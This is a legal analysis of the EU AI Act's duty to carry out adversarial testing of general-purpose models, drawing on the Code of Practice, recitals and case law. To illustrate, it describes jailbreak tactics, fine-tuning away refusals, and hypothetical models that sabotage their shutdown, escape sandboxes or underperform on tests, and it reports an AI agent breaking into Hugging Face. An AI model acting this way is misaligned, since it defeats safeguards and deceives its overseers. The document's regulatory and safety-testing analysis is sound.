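# The meaning of "adversarial testing" as a legal duty in the EU AI Act

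## The rule and the models it covers

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, legally requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models to conduct and document "adversarial testing" of those models. In ordinary usage, an adversarial test means that someone acts as an opponent and tries to make the model misbehave. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

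The Act does not define adversarial testing, although its list of definitions in Article 3 includes "general-purpose AI model", "systemic risk" and "floating-point operation". A company therefore cannot learn from Article 3 how hard it must attack its own model or when it may stop.

### What an adversarial test looks like

This kind of work is commonly called red teaming. The name comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, played the enemy to find a plan's weak points before a real enemy did. Computer security adopted the practice and the name, and companies hire people to break into their networks and report how they got in. AI laboratories later formed red teams of their own, which try to make a model behave in ways it shouldn't, often by using plain language. Other programs now carry out some of these attacks.

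An ordinary benchmark question might ask a model how a door lock works and offer four answers, one of them right. The evaluator asks a few thousand such questions and scores the model by counting its right answers. A red teamer instead tries to get the model to do something it should refuse, such as help with opening a neighbour's front door. If the model declines a direct request, she might claim to be a locksmith on an emergency call, ask for a chapter of a burglary novel with accurate detail, or split the task into six innocent-looking questions and combine the answers herself. She then records the attempts that worked. If none did, the model may still be vulnerable, because another tester may be more inventive.

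Both methods are useful for assessing risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, listed benchmarks and red teaming as ways to evaluate a model, along with human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a given task. A benchmark ends when its questions run out, but someone has to decide when to stop a red-teaming exercise, and Article 55 contains no rule for that decision.

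### The four duties of Article 55

Adversarial testing is one item in a longer list. Article 55(1), which appears in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk four duties:

- (a) to evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, adversarial testing included;
- (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use;
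- (c) to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The adversarial testing required by point (a) is distinct from the cybersecurity required by point (d), although both bring attackers to mind. Point (d) requires the provider to keep intruders away from the model, for instance from the files that contain it. An adversarial tester under point (a) may well have permission to use the model, and tries to make it misbehave. The tester's findings then help the provider mitigate risks, as point (b) requires. All four duties apply in addition to those in Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright and apply, with some exceptions, to every provider of a general-purpose model.

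The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make clear that only the Commission can enforce these duties under the Act, so national authorities cannot penalise a provider for poor adversarial testing.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help providers comply with the Act. It came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, and a provider that signs the Code can rely on that chapter to show compliance.

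Most of the best-known developers have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A provider that has not signed still owes all four duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

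### The risks that the tests look for

Article 55 speaks of systemic risks without listing them. The Code does list some. Signatories must always assess four, which Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter specifies:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as when a model helps someone to make a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer direct a model or shut it down;
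- cyber offence, the use of a model to attack computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, where a model is a means of swaying what people believe or do.

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Soares reported that experts saw two of these risks in the incident: loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks.

The place of fundamental rights is less settled. Early drafts of the Code listed infringements of these rights among the specified risks, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm. The final version puts them in the wider set of risk types in Appendix 1.1. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories use this set to compile their own list of the risks a particular model may pose. When enforcement began, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models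 under the microscope* (2026) quoted the Commission naming fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks. A signatory that adversarially tests its model only for those four must therefore also ask whether the model poses other systemic risks, which could include a serious threat to fundamental rights.

### Two dates

The duties, including the duty to test, took effect for providers of new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

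### Which models count

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. The Act sets separate conditions for being general-purpose and for carrying systemic risk.

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems that others build. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example. Nobody can draw up a list of tasks that would settle every doubtful case, so the European Commission uses training compute as a rule of thumb. This is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.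 A model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) typically takes about 10^23 FLOP to train on a large body of data.

The facts about a particular model override the rule of thumb. A speech-transcription model stays outside the class even at 10^24 FLOP if it does only transcription well, and so does a model that only plays chess. In practice, the guidelines bind only the Commission, which will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

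The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through their effects on matters such as public health and security, and it must be able to spread at scale into the products that other firms build. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the best models improve, and the Commission accepts that it sets no fixed level.

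That standard is hard to apply to a given model, so the Act adds a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text of July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so if a model with one billion parameters reaches the lower figure, a model with a hundred billion would reach the higher one on the same data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

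A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass the threshold. Developers allocate computing power well ahead, so the notice may be due before training ends. The provider may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

The Commission does not accept that existing or planned safeguards take a model out of the systemic-risk class. The duty to do adversarial testing depends on this more than on any other part of the classification rules, because if a provider could escape Article 55 by pointing to its safeguards, nobody would have a duty to find out whether they work.

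### A threshold under strain

When the Act was new, the 10^25 FLOP threshold covered very few companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of developers were involved. In 2025, CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all four.

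France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The figure in the July text is still 10^25.

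The fixed threshold has thus begun to diverge from the relative standard, as a model can now exceed 10^25 FLOP and still trail the best systems by a wide margin. Its provider must still test it adversarially unless the provider can persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission has said it will consider benchmark scores and how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, which gives the provider of a middling model some prospect of success.

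### Who has to do the testing

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based, though a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. If company A commissions a model from company B and releases it, A is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider.

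"Placing on the market" also includes offering access to a model through a programming interface or a chatbot on a website. The Commission reads it to include purely internal use as well, if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Providers of free and open-source models must also comply with Article 55 if their models carry systemic risk, and they then lose the exemption from some paperwork that the Act otherwise gives them.

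Assessment and mitigation under Article 55 must continue throughout a model's life, so one round of tests before launch is not enough. The European Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and includes everything the provider later does to the model. It is less clear when the duty begins, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's starting point when a laboratory has trained a model but not yet released it.

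Other firms often modify a model after release, commonly by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). The Commission considers such a firm a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is again based on compute. The modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

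The Commission's reason for drawing a line is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That suggests, though the Commission does not say so, that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This matters because compute is a poor guide to danger here. Further training that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original compute and still change the risk a great deal. On the compute test alone, the firm or hobbyist who does this acquires no duty under Article 55, so only the original provider has a legal duty to have tested for it.

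## What Article 55, Recital 114 and Annex XI say

The Act mentions adversarial testing of general-purpose models in three places. Article 55(1)(a) creates the duty to do this testing. Recital 114, a numbered paragraph in the Act's preamble, gives the reasons for the duty. Annex XI sets out what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The three passages differ slightly, and they do not have the same legal force.

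Article 55(1)(a) is a single clause of 34 words in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act does not define "adversarial testing", so most of what anyone can say with confidence about the duty comes from the surrounding words.

### A compulsory part of evaluation

The provider must "perform model evaluation". The Act does not define that phrase either, but evaluation is broader than adversarial testing and also covers benchmarks and uplift studies. The word "including" makes adversarial testing a required part of the evaluation. A provider that never attacks its model is therefore in breach, even if it has run every benchmark. Adversarial testing alone probably does not satisfy the duty either, because it is only part of an evaluation.

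Article 55 gives an instruction, and in an instruction, whatever follows "including" is required. If a landlord tells a departing tenant to clean the flat, including the oven, a tenant who leaves the oven dirty has not done as he was told. In a permission, "including" often introduces mere examples. A lease that allows "small pets, including hamsters" does not require the tenant to keep a hamster.

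The preamble supports this reading. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, uses "including for example" to introduce a list of risk-management policies in its passage on continuous risk assessment, but only "including" in its passage on adversarial testing. The drafters evidently knew how to mark something as an example and did not do so for adversarial testing.

If adversarial testing is part of the evaluation, it too must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is an odd requirement for a method that depends on improvisation.

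### Conducting and documenting

The provider must both conduct adversarial tests and document them. If a company hires forty people to attack its model for a month, fixes what they find and deletes the chat logs, it has breached Article 55, even though it tested the model and may have made it much safer. A company that writes a testing policy but never carries out the attacks is also in breach, because it has no tests to document.

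Article 54, on representatives, supports the same reading. The EU representative of a provider based elsewhere must verify both that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation in Annex XI and that it has fulfilled its obligations under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. A complete file does not by itself prove that the provider has met the duty to test.

### The model and the product around it

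The Act requires testing of "the model". It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot with its website, filters and connections to other software.

Whether a test counts can depend on this distinction. A chatbot might have a separate filter that blocks any question about nerve agents. If a tester types in two hundred such questions and the filter stops them all, she learns that the filter works against those questions, but not how the model would have answered them, because none reached it. If the provider also sells access to the model without the filter, customers who buy that access can learn very little from her results. It would be hard to call this adversarial testing "of the model", though it may be useful evidence about safeguards outside the model.

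Recital 114 supports the emphasis on the model, because the obligations are to apply whether the provider supplies it as a standalone model or embeds it in a system or product. A company that offers its model only inside its own chatbot therefore can't argue that there is no separate model to test.

The text does not specify which version of the model testers should attack. A laboratory usually has several, including early versions without refusal training and the version it releases. Each is in some sense "the model", and they can behave very differently under the same attack.

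### What the tests are for

The clause ends with the phrase "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Grammatically, this phrase could modify adversarial testing alone or model evaluation as a whole, but adversarial testing must serve that purpose on either reading.

This leaves out much of what companies call red teaming. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, an article from an international law firm, lists plagiarised text and pictures and breaches of data-protection law among the outputs that red teams look for. Companies have good reasons to look for these, including legal costs. But a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale, and a single plagiarised poem would not meet either condition. A provider that tested its model only for rude answers would likewise have done adversarial testing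 in the ordinary sense, but not for the purpose of Article 55.

The subject of a test does not always determine whether it concerns systemic risk, though. That depends on whether the provider designed the test to find out about a risk of that size. Scattered, random insults are trivial. But if testers find that a certain kind of prompt reliably makes a model degrade applicants from one ethnic group, and thousands of firms use that model to sort job applications, the finding concerns fundamental rights at scale. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on those rights.

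"Mitigating" is harder to interpret. A provider can comply without changing anything after a test, because "with a view to" describes an aim rather than a result. The clearest case is a competent test that finds nothing wrong. A provider can also comply if it finds a weakness, studies it and concludes, with reasons, that the risk is too small to justify a change.

The difficult case is a provider that finds a serious weakness and ignores it. It helps to ask whether anyone could have acted on the findings. Suppose the company fixed the release date, scheduled the tests for the week after and had the results sent only to its press office. Those tests were not done with a view to mitigation, and the Commission could fairly say that the company breached point (a). If the testers instead reported to a safety team with the power to delay the release, and the team read the report and did nothing,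 the company did test with a view to mitigation. Its failure falls under point (b), which requires it to actually mitigate systemic risks. The Act does not spell out this division, but without something like it, point (a) would make point (b)'s duty to mitigate redundant.

### Red teaming as an example

The term "red teaming" appears in Annex XI but not in Article 55. The annex's second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, calls for a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", as quoted by CMS.

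The abbreviation "e.g." introduces an example, so red teaming is one kind of adversarial testing, and there must be at least one other. The drafters could have written "i.e." if they had thought the two terms meant the same. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, uses the terms in the same way. It describes adversarial testing as repeated interaction with a model to bring out unwanted behaviour, and red teaming as a comprehensive form of it that simulates various types of attack.

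CMS itself is less strict. Its article refers to "red teaming requirements under the EU AI Act" and advises companies to adopt a red teaming policy and set aside a budget for it. This overstates the law, but the practical advice is sound, because a company that does thorough red teaming for systemic risks is doing something the annex expressly counts as adversarial testing.

The difference between adversarial testing and red teaming could matter to a provider that relies on automation. Suppose it has a collection of 5,000 known jailbreaks and a script that tries them all on the model every night. Each prompt was written to defeat a safeguard, so the exercise is adversarial in a reasonable sense. But nobody studies the failed attempts to devise better ones, and many practitioners would hesitate to call it red teaming. If the two terms were synonyms, the same doubt would apply to whether the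 script counts as adversarial testing. Since red teaming is only an example of adversarial testing, the script may qualify anyway. It may not be enough, though, because a collection that never changes will soon fall behind the state of the art.

It is hard to draw much from Annex XI because its sentence on adversarial testing opens with "where applicable", while its requirement to describe the provider's evaluation strategies and results has no such condition. A provider could therefore argue that adversarial testing is optional, and that the annex only requires a description from those who choose to do it.

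If "where applicable" made adversarial testing optional, the annex would contradict Article 55. This part of the annex applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 55 requires all of them to conduct such testing. The phrase makes better sense in light of the rest of the sentence, which also asks for a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". (Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.) A provider may not have made any such adaptations. It may also have used only internal or only external testers, and so have only one set of testing measures to describe. "Where applicable" therefore limits what the provider has to document and doesn't affect its duty to test.

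The inference about red teaming still holds, since "e.g." means the same whether or not a given provider has anything to report. But the sentence is an instruction about documentation, so there is no reason to expect it to explain adversarial testing fully.

### What weight recitals and annexes carry

These arguments lean on a recital and an annex, and EU courts treat the two differently.

A recital explains why the legislature adopted a rule. The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that the preamble to an act has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions.

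Recital 114 calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but Article 55(1)(a) sets no date for testing. Suppose a provider releases a model in March and begins adversarial testing in May. The Commission cannot penalise the provider for breaching Recital 114, because recitals are not binding. It does have a good argument based on the article itself, which requires testing with a view to mitigating risks. That requirement makes little sense if millions of people use the model for two months before anyone looks for its faults. The Commission can cite the recital to confirm this reading of the article.

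Recital 114 also cannot exempt a provider from adversarial testing. A provider might argue that the recital's phrase "the necessary model evaluations" excuses a model that doesn't need such testing, but the article contains no such exception, and under *Nilsson* the recital cannot create one. The recital's reference to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing" does not by itself oblige anyone to hire outside testers.

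The recital and the article also give different purposes for adversarial testing. Recital 114 presents evaluation and adversarial testing as means to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure adequate cybersecurity. Article 55(1)(a) mentions only systemic risks and leaves cybersecurity to point (d). The article prevails, so a provider that hires people to break into its own data centre can't count the exercise as adversarial testing of the model.

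An annex carries more legal weight than a recital because it is part of the enacted text and binds to the extent that an article gives it effect. Article 53(1)(a) gives effect to Annex XI by requiring the technical documentation to contain at least the information listed there. A provider with no description of its adversarial testing therefore risks breaching Article 53 as well as Article 55. The annex is only context for the meaning of "adversarial testing" in Article 55, but the legislature enacted it, so a court should give its "e.g." more weight than a similar remark in the preamble.

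The annex is also easier to change than Article 55. In the Council of the EU's French text of the Act, Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XI by delegated act in response to technological developments. The Commission could use this power to replace "red teaming" with a longer list of methods, but it has no such power to rewrite Article 55. Under Article 56(9), however, it may adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office judges a code of practice inadequate.

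The Act does not define "adversarial testing". In *easyCar* (2005), a dispute over whether car hire was a transport service, the Court of Justice held that the meaning of an undefined term in EU law depends on usual everyday language, the context and the purpose of the rules. Everyday language helps little here because few people use the term. Its meaning therefore depends mainly on the purpose of the rules and the context, including the other places where the Act deals with adversaries.

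### "Adversarial" in Article 15

Article 15(5) applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select applicants or border authorities use to assess travellers. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article lists several kinds of attack, including corruption of the training data ("data poisoning") and "adversarial examples". Recital 76 also mentions adversarial attacks on trained models.

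The term "adversarial example" comes from machine-learning research, where it has a fairly precise meaning. It is an input designed to make a model err. In a standard illustration, a few stickers on a stop sign cause an image classifier to read it as a speed limit sign, even though it looks normal to a driver.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observed in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier research had paid little attention to the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity. One argument for carrying the meaning over to Article 55 is that the same word in the same law should normally mean the same thing. Another is that providers would gain a definition that engineers already use.

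It would be a poor fit, however, because an adversarial example makes a model fail at its task, while many of the risks in Article 55 arise when the model succeeds. If a user persuades a model to give correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the answer is dangerous because it is accurate, and a test that checked only for errors would miss it.

Article 15(5) requires the provider to defend the system against outsiders, whereas Article 55(1)(a) is concerned with harm to the public. That harm may come from an ordinary paying customer's use of the model or, where the concern is loss of control, from the model with no human attacker at all. For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent to Article 15(5) is the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d).

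Recital 115 complicates this division. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a page by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, prints the recital beside the article. The recital lists "circumvention of safety measures", along with model theft and accidental leaks, among the things that cybersecurity protection should take into account. That phrase sounds very much like a description of jailbreaking. A provider could therefore argue that jailbreaks fall under point (d), and that adversarial testing under point (a) need not include them.

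The argument is weak because a provider's duty to protect its model under point (d) doesn't remove its separate duty to find out about the risks under point (a). The same jailbreak can be relevant to both duties. The passage in Recital 115 also concerns systemic risks from malicious use or attacks, which are among the risks that point (a) requires the provider to identify.

Testers can use the techniques in Article 15(5) for adversarial testing under Article 55, but those techniques do not limit the scope of the testing. An input crafted to defeat a model is a natural tool under either article. Under Article 55, the tester must also look for harm that involves no malfunction.

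### The German and French texts

The Act is equally authentic in all the official languages of the EU, so the English text has no priority, even though AI researchers mostly write in English. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions.

In the German text from the Council of the EU, the provider must carry out *Angriffstests*, literally "attack tests". The French text uses a stranger term, *essais contradictoires*. In French law, *contradictoire* describes a procedure in which each side can hear and answer the other, as when an expert examines a damaged building with both parties present. English lawyers use "adversarial" in a related sense, for trials in which two sides argue before a judge, and the French phrase looks like a translation of that sense.

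Annex XI allows for purely internal adversarial testing. This counts against a literal reading of the French, which might suggest that the tests need two parties, perhaps a tester who accuses and a developer who answers. Nothing else in Article 55 supports that reading.

On other points the versions agree and support the reading of the English. The German *wozu auch ... gehören* ("which also includes") and the French *y compris en réalisant et en documentant* ("including by carrying out and documenting") make adversarial testing part of the evaluation and require the provider to carry out and document the tests. For "mitigating", the German has *mindern* and the French *atténuer*, which mean "to lessen", so a provider does not have to prove that it has eliminated a risk.

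The German version of "adversarial testing" suggests attack, the French suggests opposition, and the English could mean either. In *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court of Justice held that all language versions must be interpreted uniformly and that, where they differ, a court should look to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, so a court does not simply adopt the reading that most versions support.

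An older example is *Stauder* (1969), which concerned a Community scheme that offered cheap butter to people on welfare. The German text required a coupon in the recipient's name, whereas other versions required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. A German pensioner objected to giving his name to the shopkeeper. The Court preferred the less burdensome reading because it was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose.

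Article 55 raises the question of whether attack tests are enough to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They cover much of the risk that a model will be misused. A tester who poses as a criminal and tries to get help with a weapon is attacking the model in any language. To study loss of control, however, testers might place a model in a simulated company, let it discover an email about plans to shut it down, and watch whether it sabotages those plans. The testers are, if anything, setting a trap rather than attacking, so "attack test" is a strained description. "Adversarial" fits well enough, since the testers treat the model itself as a possible opponent.

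A provider could cite *Stauder* in favour of the narrower German sense. It could add that this reading does not harm the Act's purpose, because a trap of this kind still falls under "model evaluation", which Article 55 requires anyway. This is a serious argument, but Article 55 leaves the contents of a model evaluation largely open, and adversarial testing is the only method it names as required in every evaluation. A provider would therefore have a much harder time explaining why it never set a trap if the trap counted as adversarial testing. The broader reading serves the stated purpose better, and a court that followed *Bouchereau* would probably adopt it, although no judgment has yet done so.

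## How regulators, standards bodies and commentators define adversarial testing

Until a court interprets "adversarial testing", a provider has to look outside the Act for a definition. Those definitions differ on whether a tester may only prompt the model or may also modify it, and on whether the model itself can be the adversary.

### Provoking a model with inputs

ZEW's definition is the narrowest, covering only repeated interaction with the model. In the April 2024 policy brief *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, Rehse, Valet and Walter explained that testers write inputs and check the outputs for any that are incorrect or undesired. Early language models, for example, would easily give false information or reveal protected training data.

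The researchers favour this method because large models are "black boxes". An engineer can often predict what a conventional program will do by reading its source code, but has to try a request on a large model to learn how it will respond, because neither the code nor the training data shows this.

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide for businesses, similarly defines adversarial testing as testing a model's robustness and security with "atypical inputs" to find and resolve risks from unexpected use. The word "atypical" is a problem because a dangerous request can be worded in an ordinary way. A model that answers a polite question about how to poison a reservoir has failed badly. ZEW's definition covers this case better because it depends on the output.

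Under either definition, a provider can easily tell whether it has done any adversarial testing, but both leave out tests that alter the model. If a provider publishes its model's parameters, an attacker doesn't need a clever prompt, because he can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A tester who does the same is doing more than interacting with the model, so on the narrow reading her work isn't adversarial testing, even if it is useful.

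Rehse and colleagues covered such attacks under red teaming, which on their account also includes attempts to change a model's parameters or steal the model. They recommended basing any comprehensive evaluation on red teaming. Their terms are not quite consistent. In one heading they call red teaming an extensive form of adversarial testing, but in the text below it they argue that red teaming should go beyond adversarial testing. Annex XI gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, which is consistent with the heading but not with the text below it. A provider that combined the annex with Rehse and colleagues' broad account of red teaming would have to count an attempt to steal its own model as adversarial testing, although the Act deals with theft under cybersecurity.

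### Adversarial testing as red teaming

CMS treats "adversarial testing" and "red teaming" as equivalent. It describes red teams as putting a model under pressure through inputs to find the prompts that produce malicious output. If red teaming means only this, equating the terms implies the narrow reading of adversarial testing.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red teaming much more broadly, as a critical-thinking exercise that tests whether a proposed solution to a complex problem is suitable and robust. The exercise goes beyond manual or automated testing by technical people. A team taking this approach might question whether the company should offer the model to schools at all. Two weeks of hostile prompts from six engineers would be only a small part of such an exercise.

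CMS equates adversarial testing with red teaming, but ZEW's researchers found no clear consensus on what red teaming means in practice. A company that accepts CMS's reading therefore still doesn't know how much it has to do.

### Any test with a capable adversary

On the broad reading, adversarial testing is any evaluation that assumes a capable adversary. The clearest support is the wording of the Code of Practice, which gives jailbreaking (which uses inputs) and fine-tuning attacks (which change the model) as examples of "adversarial pressure" on safeguards. The Code also requires evaluators to guard against deception by the model, such as deliberate underperformance in a test. On this view, the adversary may be a user, someone who has downloaded the model, or the model itself.

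This reading best suits the purpose of Article 55 because it covers both misuse and loss of control. But it could make all model evaluation count as adversarial testing, since almost any test of a dangerous ability assumes that somebody might abuse it. If that assumption were enough, a multiple-choice quiz on toxicology would be adversarial testing, and the Act's express mention of adversarial testing would add nothing to the duty to evaluate.

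The broad reading therefore needs a limit. A sensible one is to count a test as adversarial only if someone or something in it tries to defeat a safeguard or a form of oversight, or has the opportunity to do so. A fine-tuning attack would then count, as would a simulation that lets the model sabotage its own shutdown. The toxicology quiz would not count unless the evaluators designed it to catch a model that hides what it knows.

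### One example among eight

The Code does not define adversarial testing. Its glossary covers words as ordinary as "including" and "process", but neither "adversarial testing" nor "red-teaming". The statutory term appears in Measure 3.2, on model evaluations, where Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing" as an example of an evaluation method. The other examples are:

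- sets of questions and answers;
- task-based evaluations;
- benchmarks;
- human uplift studies;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault;
- simulations;
- proxy evaluations, which stand in for tests that would involve classified material.

The words "other methods" are consistent with Annex XI, where red teaming is only one kind of adversarial testing. The list as a whole is harder to reconcile with the Act, which makes adversarial testing compulsory. A signatory could follow the list by choosing only benchmarks, uplift studies and simulations of office work, and still breach Article 55(1)(a).

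The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list, to which other items may be added. The list in Measure 3.2 begins with "Examples of" instead, so it sets no minimum. The glossary has no authority over the Act, but its definition matches the reading of "including" that makes adversarial testing compulsory under Article 55.

Measure 3.2 does make one kind of test compulsory. A signatory's evaluations must include open-ended testing, which aims to find unexpected behaviour, the limits of the model's capabilities and emergent properties (roughly, traits that nobody planned). Like red teaming, open-ended testing doesn't follow a fixed list of questions, but it need not be adversarial. For example, biologists could give a model problems from their own laboratories to see how well it solves them. They might never try to get round a refusal, yet still discover that the model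 is worryingly good at designing viruses.

A defender of the Code can reply that other provisions contain the compulsory adversarial element. In the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before release, its evaluators must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misuse actors could. They must also assess the model's safeguards under adversarial pressure, which requires attacking them.

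The reply works for most models. It is weakest where a provider claims that its model would be safe even without safeguards. Under the Code, the less a provider relies on safeguards, the less deeply it has to test them, so such a provider could do very little safeguard testing. Its evaluators would still have to match the skill of misuse actors in bringing out the model's abilities, but whether that satisfies Article 55 depends on the definition of adversarial testing. On the narrow reading, the evaluators may only be measuring how well the model performs a task, so the provider could follow the Code and still breach the Act. Even the broad reading would cover their work only if something in the test resisted them, or if they were checking whether the model was hiding its abilities.

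Samwald and colleagues allowed for this mismatch by stating in the Code's objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory can easily avoid the problem by attacking each of its models that carries systemic risk and recording that it did so.

### What the Commission has published

The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. A signatory could therefore argue that the Commission considers the Code's tests sufficient for Article 55, including its adversarial testing requirement. That argument would make it awkward for the Commission to take a stricter view later, but it would not bind the Court of Justice.

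The European Commission's web page on the Code describes the Safety and Security chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices and does not define adversarial testing. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards for the Act does not mention the term. The Commission's 2025 guidelines mainly concern which models and companies the duties cover.

A common understanding of adversarial testing may emerge first in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that helps them apply the Code consistently. The AI Office could also publish its own definition. Under the Code's recitals, signatories have to interpret the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so a definition could change what they must do without an amendment to the Code.

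### Red teaming against intruders

Appendix 4.5 of the Code also uses "red-teaming", but there it means testing the company's security. The appendix lists frequent red teaming as a way to check how well a signatory controls access to its networks and premises, and to find security gaps. For example, a hired team might send staff a fake email from the IT department, or follow an engineer through a locked door and look for an unlocked computer. Such an exercise serves the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), but it doesn't test how the model responds to dangerous requests.

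The two kinds of testing also have different exceptions. A signatory may replace the red teaming in Appendix 4.5 with another measure that achieves the same objective. It need not do this red teaming for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. The Code's security commitments also end once the signatory has published the model's parameters or securely deleted them. Publishing the parameters does not remove the duty to test the model adversarially, and it makes that testing more important because anyone can then alter the model.

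The Code also describes intruders much more precisely than jailbreakers. A signatory's security goal must cover outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. For attacks on the model's behaviour, the Code gives no such figures and refers only to the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. A provider could similarly state in its test plan how many attackers it assumes, how skilled they are and how much they can spend.

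Some tests serve both duties. The Code counts AI models among possible insider threats, and it lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as protection against a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. An evaluator who tells a model to break out of a sandbox learns whether the sandbox is secure, which concerns cybersecurity, and whether the model is able to escape, which is relevant to loss of control. The provider could fairly record the exercise under both points, as long as the evaluator studied the model as well as the sandbox.

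### Beyond what competitors do

Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code's glossary defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.

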